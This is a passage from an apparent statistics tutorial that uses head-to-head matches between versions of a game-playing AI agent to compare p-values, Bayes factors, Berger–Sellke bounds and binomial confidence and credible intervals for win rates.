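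For AgenticSTS, the null hypothesis is that both versions share one unknown win rate, and the alternative is that each has its own. With uniform priors on the win rates, the probability of 6 wins and 3 wins in 10 games each is 25,200/3,527,160, or 0.0071, under the null and 1/121, or 0.0083, under the alternative. The Bayes factor is 1.16 in favour of different win rates, and the probability of equality is again 0.46. It is fairer to compare the version that won 6 games with the one that had the fuller prompt but no skills, which won 4 of 10. That comparison gives odds of 1.4 to 1 in favour of equality.

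The same calculation for other scores in a 30-game match gives these results:

| Wins in 30 | Two-sided p-value | Bayes factor for a difference | Posterior probability of equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| 18 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.099 | 1.15 | 0.46 |
| 21 | 0.043 | 2.4 | 0.29 |
| 22 | 0.016 | 5.9 | 0.14 |
| 23 | 0.005 | 17 | 0.06 |
| 24 | 0.001 | 58 | 0.02 |

At 21 wins the result is significant at the 5 percent level, yet the probability that the agent and the baseline are equally strong is still 0.29. The top rows show evidence for the null hypothesis, which a p-value can't provide. A 15–15 draw favours equal strength by 4.5 to 1.

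### How the alternative changes the Bayes factor

"The two differ" is not a single prediction, and the Bayes factor depends on which win rates the alternative treats as likely:

| Alternative to exact equality | Bayes factor after 20–10 | Posterior probability of equality |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 1.15 | 0.46 |
| Beta(50, 50) | 1.3 | 0.44 |
| Beta(20, 20) | 1.6 | 0.39 |
| Uniform from 0.5 to 1 | 2.2 | 0.31 |
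| Exactly 0.6 | 4.1 | 0.20 |
| Exactly 2/3 | 5.5 | 0.15 |

The fourth row is for a developer who is certain that the change can't do harm. A 20–10 win is very unlikely at win rates below 0.5, so removing those rates from the alternative nearly doubles its average likelihood. Developers can rarely be that certain, since a longer prompt or an extra module can also make the agent play worse.

The Bayes factor of 5.5 in the last row is the highest that any prior can give for this match, because no win rate makes the score more probable than the observed share does.

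An alternative can be too narrow as well as too wide. Beta(50, 50) is so concentrated around 0.5 that it predicts nearly the same scores as equality. Beta(6, 6) is the symmetric Beta prior that fits this score best, and the score favours it over equality by only 1.8 to 1. The choice of alternative also matters when the score is level. A 15–15 score favours equality by 4.5 to 1 over the uniform alternative, but by only 1.3 to 1 over Beta(20, 20).

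### Berger and Sellke's lower bounds

Since the answer depends on the alternative, a defender of p-values could suspect that a Bayesian had picked an unhelpful one. Berger and Sellke (1987), in *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, met this suspicion by letting the alternative be as helpful as possible. (This is James Berger, not the Roger Berger who wrote with Casella.) They gave the null hypothesis a prior probability of one half and searched whole classes of alternatives for the one that makes its posterior probability smallest. Their main results are for a measurement with bell-shaped error of known size and a two-sided test. The last column applies the same search to the match, using the exact binomial formula and, in the bottom row, symmetric Beta priors in place of bell curves:

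| Alternatives allowed | Lowest probability of the null at p = 0.05 | At p = 0.01 | After 20–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.128 | 0.035 | 0.15 |
| Symmetric about the null value | 0.227 | 0.068 | 0.27 |
| Symmetric and unimodal | 0.290 | 0.109 | 0.33 |
| Bell curves centred on the null value | 0.321 | 0.133 | 0.36 |

In the first row, the alternative that best fits the data puts all its probability on the observed value. If that value is t standard errors from the null value, the null hypothesis is exp(−t²/2) times as likely as the alternative. A two-sided p-value of 0.05 means t = 1.96, so the ratio is 0.146 and the probability of the null hypothesis is 0.146/1.146 = 0.128. In the second row, the best alternative divides its probability between the observed value and its mirror image, which adds almost nothing to the likelihood. In the third, the best alternative is uniform over an interval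 around the null value, which for the match runs from about 27 to 73 percent.

Berger and Sellke consider the third class large enough to contain any prior that an objective analyst would use, because a prior with a peak elsewhere would favour particular alternatives. On that view, a p-value of 0.05 leaves the null hypothesis with a probability of at least 0.29. Many readers take the p-value to mean that this probability is 0.05. Berger and Sellke calculated that, to get it that low with a symmetric alternative, an analyst would have to be biased enough to give the null hypothesis a prior probability of only 0.15 and then, after seeing the data, choose the alternative that lowers the posterior most.

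These are lower bounds, and Pratt stresses in *Comment*, a reply printed with the paper, that the true figure may be far higher. The alternatives that produce the bounds all depend on the data, so nobody could have held them in advance. Pratt also credits most of the results to a 1963 article by Edwards, Lindman and Savage, which statisticians had largely ignored. The bounds don't carry over to every kind of error. For a single measurement with Cauchy error, which produces wild outliers, the third bound approaches the p-value as the observation becomes more extreme. Win counts are much closer to the bell curve.

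Berger and Sellke attribute the disagreement to the p-value's use of tail probability. A p-value replaces the actual result with the weaker statement that the result was at least this extreme, which looks like stronger evidence against the null hypothesis. Suppose someone hears only that one player won at least 20 of the 30 games. Such a score has a probability of 9.9 percent if the players are equal and 71 percent under the uniform alternative (22 of the 31 possible scores), so the Bayes factor against equality is 7.2. It falls to 1.15 once they learn that the score was exactly 20–10, the least lopsided of those scores. Jeffreys had made the same objection, that a p-value counts against a hypothesis because "it has not predicted something that has not happened".

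### A bound that needs only the p-value

A reader of a published comparison often has the p-value but not the scores. Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, offer a formula for this case. The Bayes factor in favour of the null hypothesis is at least

−e × p × ln(p)

where e is 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. At p = 0.05 this is 0.407, so the odds against the null hypothesis rise by a factor of at most about 2.5. Starting from even odds, the null keeps a probability of at least 0.29. At p = 0.01 the odds rise by at most 8.

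The formula comes from treating the p-value itself as the data. If the null hypothesis is true, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their density is 1 everywhere. If it is false, small p-values are more common, which can be described simply by the density ξp^(ξ−1), with ξ (xi) between 0 and 1. A smaller ξ concentrates the p-values closer to zero. The density at the reported p is greatest when ξ = −1/ln(p), where it equals 1/(−e p ln p). This is the largest Bayes factor against the null that this family of densities allows.

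For this bound to hold, the p-value must be below 1/e, or 0.368, because otherwise the best ξ in the derivation would exceed 1. The Fisher p-value of 0.370 for AgenticSTS is just too large. The alternative must also produce p-values whose density falls smoothly as they grow, as in this family and a somewhat wider one. An alternative concentrated on two symmetric points can violate this condition by producing many p-values of about the same size, which is why the bound of 0.227 in the table above is lower than 0.29. For symmetric unimodal alternatives, the formula agrees almost exactly with Berger and Sellke's method. At p = 0.05, the smallest Bayes factor for the null is 0.407 by the formula and 0.408 by their method.

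Win counts break a third condition, because their p-values can take only certain values and so aren't evenly spread under the null. For the match, the two-sided p-value of 0.099 gives a maximum Bayes factor of 1.6, but a uniform alternative from 27 to 73 percent exceeds that maximum, reaching 2.0. The mid-p-value of 0.071 gives a maximum of 2.0, so it is better to use in the formula.

### How many winning variants are duds

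The argument doesn't require degrees of belief. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 variants of an agent, each in a 30-game match against the baseline. Half are duds with a true win rate of 50 percent, and the other half are improved variants with a true win rate of 60 percent. A variant passes a one-sided test at the 0.05 level if it wins at least 20 games. About 25 duds and 146 improved variants will pass, so 14 percent of those that pass are duds. About 14 duds and 58 improved variants will win exactly 20 games, so 20 percent of that group are duds.

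The share is lower in the first group because it includes scores such as 24–6, which duds almost never achieve. Someone who knows that a variant won 20–10 should use the second figure. Both figures depend heavily on how many duds there were to begin with:

| Duds among all variants | Among variants with 20 or more wins | Among variants with exactly 20 wins |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 6% |
| 50% | 14% | 20% |
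| 90% | 60% | 69% |

The error rate in all three rows is the 4.9 percent of duds that pass, whereas the table gives shares of the winners.

Sellke and colleagues describe a simulation of the same kind, in which half of a long series of experimental drugs have a negligible effect. Among the drugs with a p-value close to 0.05, at least 23 percent are ineffective, whatever effects the other drugs have, and the share is typically close to half. Among all drugs with a p-value below 0.05, the minimum drops to 4.8 percent. They call it "an egregious mistake" to report a statement about all p-values below 0.05 when the observed p-value was 0.049.

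Their explanation is that real effects of any size rarely produce a p-value near 0.05. Ineffective drugs produce a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05 one percent of the time. Effective drugs do so at most 3.7 percent of the time, and that maximum occurs when the true effect is about two standard errors. Weaker effects usually give larger p-values, and stronger effects usually give much smaller ones. Similarly, an agent with a true win rate of 90 percent would win exactly 20 of 30 games only 0.04 percent of the time, far less often than an agent that is no better than the baseline.

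Berger (2003), in *Could Fisher, Jeffreys and Neyman Have Agreed on Testing?*, applies the calculation to epidemiology, using Sterne and Davey Smith's estimate that about 90 percent of the null hypotheses tested there are true. At least 72 percent of the null hypotheses with a p-value near 0.05 would then be true.

### Whether the lump is a bias

The conclusion that p-values overstate the evidence depends on the lump of prior probability, and Casella and Berger object to that lump. They argue that most experimenters want to know whether a new treatment is better, so the natural null hypothesis is "no better", which covers a range of values. An analyst who gives this range a probability of one half must still decide how to distribute it among those values. When the treatment has come out ahead, the value at the edge of the range fits the data better than any other value in it, so putting the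 whole one half there favours the null hypothesis as much as any distribution can.

Suppose "no better" has a prior probability of one half and the alternative is uniform from 0.5 to 1. After the match, the posterior probability of "no better" is 0.035 if its prior probability is spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, but 0.31 if all of it is placed at exactly 0.5.

Stephen Vardeman, who commented on both papers, objected more simply that scientists asked to sketch their beliefs about a physical constant would draw a smooth hump around the best current value, without a spike. He thought that "competent scientists do not believe their own models", and that their reluctance to give up a theory belongs in the loss function rather than in the prior.

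In their rejoinder, Berger and Sellke gave the example of a trial of vitamin C against the common cold. People who doubt that vitamin C works think it does roughly nothing, so a prior that spreads their doubt evenly over all harmful effects misrepresents them. Similarly, someone who doubts that a prompt tweak helps expects the new version to win about half its games, but the calculation that gives 0.035 assigns as much probability to win rates near 10 percent as to those near 50. Casella and Berger are right that the lump is the choice most favourable to the null hypothesis. Whether it is also a bias depends on whether the observer has reason to expect no effect.

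The null hypothesis can be a win rate of exactly 50 percent, even though any change to a prompt probably alters the rate by some minute amount, because a few dozen games can't distinguish 50 percent from 50.1. Sellke and colleagues give a rule for when a small interval behaves like a point: its half-width must be less than a quarter of the standard error. For 30 games between equal players, the standard error is 9.1 percentage points, so the null hypothesis can cover every win rate from 47.7 to 52.3 percent. Spreading the null's prior probability evenly over that interval changes the Bayes factor for a difference only from 1.15 to 1.13. Even an interval from 45 to 55 percent gives 1.04.

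Berger and Sellke proved that their bound for symmetric alternatives stays exactly the same as long as the observed value lies at least one standard error outside the interval. For this match, the interval can be as wide as 42.5 to 57.5 percent. The lump of prior probability therefore represents a belief that the change makes little difference, which is easier to defend than a belief in perfect equality.

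Berger and Sellke also constructed an example very close to a head-to-head match. Judges compare two new treatments in pairs and choose the better one each time. There is an even chance that neither treatment does anything, which puts θ very near 0.5. If they do have effects, past experience suggests that θ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Berger and Sellke applied this prior to the three election polls that Carl Morris had used, all with a one-sided p-value near 0.02:

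| Result | Probability of "not ahead" without a lump | Probability of "no difference" with a lump |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 0.204 | 0.436 |
| 115 of 200 | 0.047 | 0.302 |
| 1,046 of 2,000 | 0.024 | 0.387 |

If the prior has no lump of probability on exact equality, the null hypothesis becomes less probable as the sample grows. With a lump, its probability first falls and then rises. Morris's prior has no lump and suits the election, because nobody has a special reason to expect exactly 50 percent. Berger and Sellke's prior has one and suits the treatments. For the 20–10 match, Berger and Sellke's prior gives a probability of 0.44 that there is no difference.

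### Whether a posterior is the right standard

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, disputes a different premise in a comment printed with Berger's 2003 paper. The claim that p-values overstate the evidence requires some other measure of evidence, and the critics use posterior probability. Significance tests were never meant to produce posterior probabilities, so Mayo sees no reason to fault the p-value when the two disagree.

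Mayo's example is a trial in which hormone replacement therapy was followed by more cases of breast cancer and blood clots, with a p-value of, say, 0.02. To apply the base-rate argument, which Mayo calls "innocence by association", one would need a pool of similar null hypotheses and the share of them that are true. The pool could cover all medical treatments, only hormonal drugs, or only treatments for women, and each would give a different share. Nobody would know the share for any pool, only how many of its hypotheses earlier tests had failed to reject. And even if half the hypotheses in the pool were true, that would be no reason to discount the evidence about this therapy.

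Mayo also points out that an analyst who dismisses a result with a p-value near 0.05 because the null hypothesis still has a probability of 20 percent will dismiss a real effect 80 percent of the time. In the base-rate example, a developer who rejected every variant with a 20–10 score would discard 58 improved variants along with 14 unimproved ones.

Mayo proposes instead to report how severely the data have tested each claim, meaning how probable a less impressive result would have been if the claim were false. For the match, the claim that θ exceeds 0.5 has a severity of 0.95, because an agent equal to the baseline would win fewer than 20 games 95 percent of the time. The severity is 0.86 for the claim that θ exceeds 0.55 and 0.71 for the claim that it exceeds 0.6. These values are close to the posterior probabilities of 0.965, 0.894 and 0.755 that a uniform prior without a lump gives for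 the same claims, but they aren't probabilities that the claims are true.

Berger and Sellke had already answered in 1987 that people run tests to find out whether hypotheses are true, and that most non-specialists read the p-value as the probability of the null hypothesis, despite the textbook definition. In their rejoinder they added that their case doesn't need prior beliefs, since one can compare how well the null value and the alternatives predict the data. The ceiling of 5.5 for the match is such a comparison. Mayo would still object that a likelihood ratio doesn't control how often a procedure leads to error.

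Mayo's objection succeeds against the claim that p-values are wrong. But a reader who has mistaken a p-value of 0.049 for the probability that the agent is no better than the baseline still needs to know that this probability could be 0.035, or 0.48 if the prior assigns some probability to the two being exactly equal.

The objection about the pool is weaker for agents than for medicine, because a developer may have tested hundreds of variants of one agent against one baseline. The developer can use the record of those tests to estimate how many variants were no better than the baseline. If improved variants win 60 percent of their games, then 17 percent of all variants should reach 20 wins when half are no better than the baseline, and 7 percent when nine in ten are no better. But the estimate depends on the assumed 60 percent, because many small improvements would produce much the same record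 as a few large ones among variants that did not improve.

### The Jeffreys–Lindley effect

The conflict between p-values and point-null posteriors becomes extreme as the number of games grows. In an example from Berger and Sellke, the prior under the alternative is bell-shaped, with the same spread as a single observation. If the p-value stays at 0.05, the probability of the null hypothesis is 0.42 with 20 observations, 0.52 with 50 and 0.82 with 1,000, and it approaches 1 as the sample keeps growing. Jeffreys noticed the effect, and Dennis Lindley made it famous in 1957.

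Suppose an agent wins 1,550 of 3,000 games. The observed share is 1.83 standard errors above one half, as in the 20–10 match, and both results have a two-sided mid-p-value of about 0.07. With a lump on 0.5 and a uniform alternative, the match gave a Bayes factor of 1.15 for a difference. The longer series favours equality by 8.3 to 1, so the probability of a difference is only 0.11.

This happens because the uniform alternative is so wide. After 3,000 games, only win rates within about two points of 51.7 percent fit the result well, and a uniform prior gives them very little probability. The result is therefore 44 times less probable under the uniform alternative than under the best-fitting win rate. After 30 games, a much wider range of win rates fits, and the factor is only 4.7. In general, the factor grows with the square root of the number of games. With the narrower Beta(20, 20) as the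 alternative, the longer series favours equality by only 1.7 to 1.

Some statisticians blame the effect on the lump of prior probability at θ = 0.5. Luis Pericchi, another commentator on Berger's 2003 paper, replies with a test between two single values, which has no such lump. For agents, the equivalent is to suppose that θ is either 0.5 or 0.6. A score of 1,550 in 3,000 has a one-sided p-value of 0.035, which would reject 0.5 at the usual threshold. But 51.7 percent is far closer to 50 than to 60, and the likelihood ratio in favour of 0.5 is about 6 × 10^17.

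Frequentists avoid the mistake in their own way. Mayo points out that the same p-value indicates a smaller departure from the null hypothesis in a larger sample, so the longer series would be very poor evidence that θ exceeds 0.55. I. J. Good, in the discussion printed with Casella and Berger's paper, suggested rescaling every p-value to a standard sample of 100 by multiplying it by √(n/100), up to a maximum of one half. This raises the ordinary two-sided p-value of the 3,000-game series from 0.071 to 0.39. Over a few dozen games the effect is mild, and most of the gap between 0.035 and 0.46 comes from the lump.

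### Prompt tweaks, idle modules and new models

An added module that the agent never calls is the clearest case for putting a lump of prior probability at equality. If the module also leaves the prompt unchanged, the two versions are the same program and any difference in wins is luck. In that case, the developer can check the logs instead of relying on a prior, because if the agent never called the module, the two versions are equally strong whatever the score.

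A reworded prompt changes the agent's input, so its win rate probably moves a little. The lump of prior probability at 50 percent then represents all changes too small for 30 games to detect, those that leave the win rate within about two points of 50 percent. Giving the lump a probability of one half is conventional, and reasonable for a developer with no record of earlier tweaks. If most earlier tweaks proved worthless in longer tests, the probability should be higher. The alternative should be narrow, such as Beta(20, 20), because a tweak that works is very unlikely to produce a win rate of 90 percent. With these choices, the probability that the tweak has almost no effect is 0.39 after a 20–10 win.

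When a developer replaces the underlying language model with one trained separately, there is no reason to expect the agent and the baseline to be equally strong. Nobody would believe in a lump of prior probability on a win rate of exactly 0.5, so a smooth prior is the defensible choice. After a 20–10 result, the probability that the agent is stronger is then between 0.89 and 0.965, depending on how large a difference the developer expected.

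The skills in AgenticSTS fall between these cases. The agent reads the strategy guides, so they must have some influence, but a guide that repeats what the language model already knows could easily leave the win rate almost unchanged. With only ten games on each side, a quarter of the standard error is more than 5 percentage points, so any effect smaller than that counts as "no effect" in this comparison. A reader who thinks an effect that small is as plausible as a larger one can use the lump, which gives a probability of about 0.46 for "little or no effect". A reader who has seen similar guides help in other games has reason to use a smaller lump or none. Having no lump gives the earlier 0.90 from the uniform priors or 0.85 from Howard's linked one.

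## Confidence intervals and credible intervals for a win rate

After an agent wins 20–10, its developer may want to know how much better it is, as well as whether it is better at all. An interval gives a range of win rates instead of a yes-or-no answer. Most published intervals are labeled "95 percent", which frequentists and Bayesians interpret differently.

A confidence interval comes from a procedure that turns any score into a range. If two agents played many 30-game matches at the same true win rate θ, the range from a 95 percent procedure would contain θ in at least 95 percent of the matches. This share, called the procedure's coverage, describes the procedure over many matches and doesn't depend on a prior.

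A 95 percent credible interval is a range that holds 95 percent of the posterior probability, so θ has a 95 percent probability of lying inside it, given the prior and this one score. Many ranges meet that description. The usual choice is the equal-tailed interval, which leaves 2.5 percent of the posterior on each side.

### Five intervals for 20 wins in 30

The last two columns give the exact coverage of each method over 30-game matches, for two possible true win rates:

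| Method | 95% interval after 20–10 | Coverage if θ = 0.5 | Coverage if θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.498 to 0.835 | 95.7% | 80.9% |
| Wilson | 0.488 to 0.808 | 95.7% | 97.4% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.472 to 0.827 | 95.7% | 99.2% |
| Credible, uniform prior | 0.486 to 0.808 | 95.7% | 97.4% |
| Credible, Jeffreys prior Beta(½, ½) | 0.489 to 0.814 | 95.7% | 93.2% |

All five intervals contain 0.5, which fits the two-sided p-value of 0.099. They also contain 0.8, so the results are compatible with both an equal player and one that wins four games in five.

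The normal approximation is the textbook interval, p̂ ± 1.96 standard errors, or 0.667 ± 0.169. It calculates the standard error as if the observed share were the true win rate. Wilson's interval, from 1927, uses the standard error that each candidate win rate would itself produce. It keeps every θ for which the observed share lies within 1.96 of those standard errors, |p̂ − θ| ≤ z√(θ(1 − θ)/n) with z = 1.96. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in θ, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

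(k + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √(np̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4)

For k = 20 wins in n = 30 games, the 95% Wilson interval is 0.648 ± 0.160. Its centre is the share of wins after adding 1.92 wins and 1.92 losses to the score, which pulls it towards one half. The Agresti–Coull interval rounds these additions to two wins and two losses and then uses the textbook formula, which gives 0.486 to 0.808. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025) uses both the Agresti–Coull and the Clopper–Pearson interval to pick the best game-playing agent.

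The Clopper–Pearson interval inverts the exact binomial test. It contains every win rate that the test does not reject at 2.5 percent in each tail. At a win rate of 0.472, the probability of 20 or more wins is 2.5 percent, so the test rejects any lower rate. At 0.827, the probability of 20 or fewer wins is 2.5 percent, so the test rejects any higher rate. A one-sided version, with the whole 5 percent on the low side, runs from 0.5006 to 1 and just excludes 0.5, consistent with the one-sided p-value of 0.049.

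The same limits can be computed from two Bayesian posteriors, as Thulin (2013) does in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*. The lower limit is the 2.5 percent point of Beta(20, 11), the posterior from a Beta(0, 1) prior. The upper limit is the 97.5 percent point of Beta(21, 10), the posterior from a Beta(1, 0) prior. Both priors are extreme, and each pushes its limit outwards.

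### Why the Wilson and uniform-prior intervals nearly coincide

With a uniform prior, the posterior probability that θ is below x equals the probability of more than 20 wins at a win rate of x, plus x times the probability of exactly 20. At the lower end of the credible interval, x is 0.486, so the Bayesian calculation counts just under half the probability of exactly 20 wins, almost the same as a mid-p-value. Clopper–Pearson counts all of that probability. The Wilson interval uses a normal curve without correcting for wins being whole numbers, so in effect it also counts about half.

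The methods therefore invert nearly the same test. The Jeffreys interval behaves similarly. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) notes that the Jeffreys interval always lies inside the Clopper–Pearson interval and roughly equals the interval from mid-p-values. But the agreement depends on the prior. With the more sceptical Beta(20, 20) prior, the credible interval for the match is 0.455 to 0.684, while the Wilson interval is unchanged.

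### Ten wins in ten games

When an agent wins or loses all its games, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero and the normal interval has zero width. Ten wins in ten give 1.00 to 1.00, which implies that the agent can never lose, and ten losses give 0.00 to 0.00. The other methods give more sensible ranges for ten wins: 0.722 to 1 for Wilson, 0.692 to 1 for Clopper–Pearson, and 0.715 to 0.998 for the credible interval with a uniform prior.

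Bowyer and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied the normal formula to published results on two language-model benchmarks of 15 and 20 questions. Some of the intervals had zero width or extended past 0 or 1. *Mastering Da Vinci Code* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to compare agents at a game of deducing an opponent's hidden number tiles. It reports one language model's 8 wins in 29 games against the baseline as 27.6 ± 16.3 percent, or 11.3 to 43.9. Wilson's interval is 14.7 to 45.7, so the choice of formula matters little here, but the normal formula would have given 0.0 ± 0.0 if the model had lost all 29 games.

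Equal-tailed credible intervals have a smaller flaw at the extremes. With a uniform prior, the interval for ten wins in ten games stops at 0.998, so if the true win rate is 0.999, no ten-game score gives an interval that contains it. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) counts such zero coverage against Bayesian intervals. An easy fix is to report the most probable 95 percent of the posterior instead, which for ten wins runs from 0.762 to 1.

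### Average and guaranteed coverage

Clopper–Pearson guarantees coverage of at least 95 percent at every possible win rate. Because wins come in whole numbers, its actual coverage is usually higher, such as the 99.2 percent in the table. Wilson and Jeffreys intervals are meant to have coverage close to 95 percent on average over the possible win rates, and their coverage is below 95 percent at some of them. For example, if an agent's true win rate is 99.5 percent, the Wilson interval will contain it in only 86 percent of 30-game matches.

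The normal interval's coverage is not guaranteed to reach 95 percent, nor is it close to 95 percent on average. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that its coverage is erratic even between equal players, where it should work best. Coverage is 95.1 percent over 17 games, 90.4 percent over 18 and 91.9 percent over 40. The 40-game figure falls short even though 40 games between equal players easily meet the condition textbooks often set for using the formula, that the expected numbers of wins and losses are both at least 5 or 10. For 40 games or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval.

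This guarantee makes the Clopper–Pearson interval wider. Thulin calculated that, for n games, it is wider than the Wilson or Jeffreys interval by about 1/n on average, whatever the win rate. For the match, the Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.355 wide and the Jeffreys interval is 0.325 wide, a difference close to the predicted 1/30. Thulin's formula also gives the number of games needed for a chosen width. If the true win rate is near 60 percent, a Clopper–Pearson interval 20 percentage points wide takes about 102 games, and one 10 points wide takes about 389.

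Thulin notes that some regulators require exact intervals, and that guaranteed coverage makes sense where the binomial model is accurate. A developer comparing two versions of an agent seldom needs that guarantee. When the players are well matched, all the methods except the normal approximation have coverage close to the nominal level, so the extra width of an exact interval gains little.

A compromise is to shrink the Clopper–Pearson interval until its coverage averages 95 percent over a chosen prior. *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) found that this works better than the Wilson or Jeffreys interval if the true rate is believed to be near 0 or 1, but that the Wilson interval is preferable for rates closer to one half.

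### Simulations for language-model benchmarks

Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on simulated benchmark results, which follow the same model as wins and losses. They drew 100 true success rates from a uniform distribution. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 results), or 80,000 datasets in all. For every dataset, they computed intervals at 100 confidence levels from 80 to 99.5 percent and checked whether each interval contained the true rate.

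Wilson intervals and uniform-prior credible intervals came close to their stated coverage at every sample size, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were too wide. Normal intervals fell well short of their stated coverage. Even with 100 results, the 95 percent intervals covered the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. The bootstrap, which draws thousands of new samples from the observed results with replacement and reports the middle 95 percent of their averages, also did badly. After ten wins in ten games, every resample also has ten wins, so the bootstrap interval shrinks to a single point, as the normal interval does.

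The design favours the Bayesian method, whose prior is the same uniform distribution that the researchers used to draw the success rates. Because the prior matches that distribution, each interval holds 95 percent of the correct posterior, so on average 95 percent of the intervals must contain the true rate, whether the dataset has 3 results or 3,000. The simulation is more informative about the normal interval, whose coverage under the same uniform distribution is, by exact calculation, about 50 percent with 3 results and 77 percent with 10.

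To check for this problem, Bowyer and colleagues kept the uniform prior in the analysis but drew the true rates from narrower distributions, centred near 17, 50 and 83 percent. The credible intervals were then too wide, which is a conservative error, and the excess width shrank quickly as the data grew. To test frequentist coverage, they also held the rate fixed at 50, 80 or 95 percent, simulated 3,000 datasets for each, and found much the same behaviour. A uniform prior is therefore a safe default for coverage, but some other priors are not. With the sceptical Beta(200, 200) prior, a 30-game interval would never contain a true win rate of two thirds, because even 30 straight wins give an upper limit of only 0.58.

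### The evalstats simulations

In September 2026, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, introduced evalstats, a Python package that chooses statistical methods for small AI evaluations. Arawjo based its defaults on simulations with twelve fixed success rates from 2 to 98 percent, so no method had the benefit of a matching prior. The table shows the average coverage of 95 percent intervals for pass-or-fail results:

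| Method | 15 results | 30 | 50 | 100 | Lowest in any setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 91.4% | 16.6% |
| Normal approximation | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 91.3% | 16.6% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 94.6% | 90.8% |
| Jeffreys | 96.3% | 95.0% | 94.7% | 95.1% | 89.0% |

Clopper–Pearson coverage averaged 97.6 percent and never fell below 95 percent. Coverage was so low for the bootstrap and the normal interval partly because seven of the twelve success rates were at most 10 percent or at least 90 percent, where these methods are weakest. When Arawjo drew small samples from real benchmark results instead, bootstrap coverage was 85.5 percent with 15 results and 90.9 percent with 30, still below 95 percent but much closer to it. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 results.

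The Wilson and Jeffreys intervals performed about equally well, and evalstats uses Wilson because Arawjo wanted a consistently frequentist package. The package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo says the simulations loosely informed this cutoff. In them, 15 was the sample size at which false alarms were hardest to control without losing power.

The ten games per version in AgenticSTS would therefore produce no output. Refusing protects users who would ignore how wide an interval is, but a good method still gives a valid, though wide, interval for ten games. The Wilson interval for 6 wins in 10 is 0.31 to 0.83, which fairly reflects how little ten games reveal. Ten wins in ten would still be informative, because every reasonable method would put the win rate above about 0.69.

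### Whether the interval in hand has a 95 percent probability

Many readers would take Wilson's interval for the match to mean that θ has a 95 percent probability of lying between 0.488 and 0.808. Bowyer and colleagues point out that this common reading mistakes a confidence interval for a credible interval. In the frequentist view, θ is fixed, and so is the range once the games have been played, so θ is either inside it or outside. The 95 percent is the procedure's coverage before the games, and the definition of coverage doesn't assign that probability to any particular range.

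A procedure's coverage can differ completely from the probability that a particular range it reports contains θ. Suppose a procedure ignores the games and rolls a twenty-sided die, reporting an empty range on a 20 and the range 0 to 1 otherwise. Its coverage is exactly 95 percent, but anyone who sees the range knows whether it contains θ.

A more realistic case is an added module that the agent never calls, so θ is exactly 0.5. If the new version wins 21 of 30 games by luck, Wilson's interval is 0.52 to 0.83, and the probability that it contains θ is zero. The procedure is still sound, because the interval misses θ in only 4.3 percent of such matches.

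When the prior is weak, reading a confidence interval as a credible interval makes little numerical difference. Under a uniform prior, the posterior probability that θ lies in Wilson's 95% interval for the 20–10 match is 0.949, so a reader who made this mistake would still have almost exactly the right probability. Arawjo also treats the distinction lightly, calling all the package's intervals confidence intervals "for simplicity", including those from Bayesian methods.

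The reply weakens as the prior becomes stronger. The probability that the same interval contains θ is 0.92 with a Beta(20, 20) prior, 0.88 with Beta(50, 50) and 0.84 with Beta(200, 200). The reply can fail badly if the prior puts substantial probability on exact equality. With half the prior on θ = 0.5 and the rest spread uniformly, the probability that the players are equal is still 0.29 after a 21–9 win. Wilson's interval for that score excludes 0.5, so the probability that it contains θ is about 0.67.

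A developer with no strong expectations about the win rate can read a Wilson interval as a credible interval without being misled. The same reading can mislead a developer who has only reworded one line of a prompt, because they have reason to expect the change to have little effect.

### An interval for the difference between two win rates

In a two-arm comparison, the developer needs an interval for the difference between two win rates. With uniform priors, this interval is the middle 95 percent of the differences between paired random draws from the two posteriors, the same draws used to compute the probability of superiority. For 6 wins in 10 against 3 in 10, it runs from about −0.13 to 0.60, so the skills in AgenticSTS may lower the agent's win rate by as much as 13 percentage points or raise it by as much as 60. The interval is more informative than the p-value of 0.37, which doesn't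 show how large a benefit the data still allow.

The normal formula gives 0.30 ± 0.42, or −0.12 to 0.72. Newcombe's hybrid score interval, a better frequentist method, combines the ends of the two Wilson intervals. It gives −0.12 to 0.60, almost the same as the Bayesian answer. Bowyer and colleagues note that Newcombe's method is harder to implement and missing from standard software libraries.

In the researchers' simulations of two models tested separately, the normal interval for the difference in success rates had coverage far below its target in small samples, while the credible interval was accurate at every sample size. They also tested intervals for the odds ratio, which is one model's odds of success divided by the other's. The standard frequentist interval for this ratio, which inverts Fisher's exact test, guarantees coverage but is often very wide. With 10 results per model, 17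 percent of these intervals were infinitely wide, and with 30 results, 6.5 percent were. The researchers again drew both success rates from the uniform distribution that their Bayesian method assumes. When they used distributions that didn't match this assumption, the credible intervals generally still did at least as well as the normal ones.

Two agents can also play the same random seeds, so that an easy seed helps both. Analyzing the results in pairs can cancel out this shared luck and give a narrower interval. Bowyer and colleagues found that only Bayesian methods reached their stated coverage on small paired samples. Arawjo tested more methods and found that a frequentist one, Bonett and Price's adjusted normal interval, had better worst-case coverage than the paired Bayesian method (91.7 percent versus 89.0 percent across the simulated settings).

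### Why overlapping intervals are a poor test

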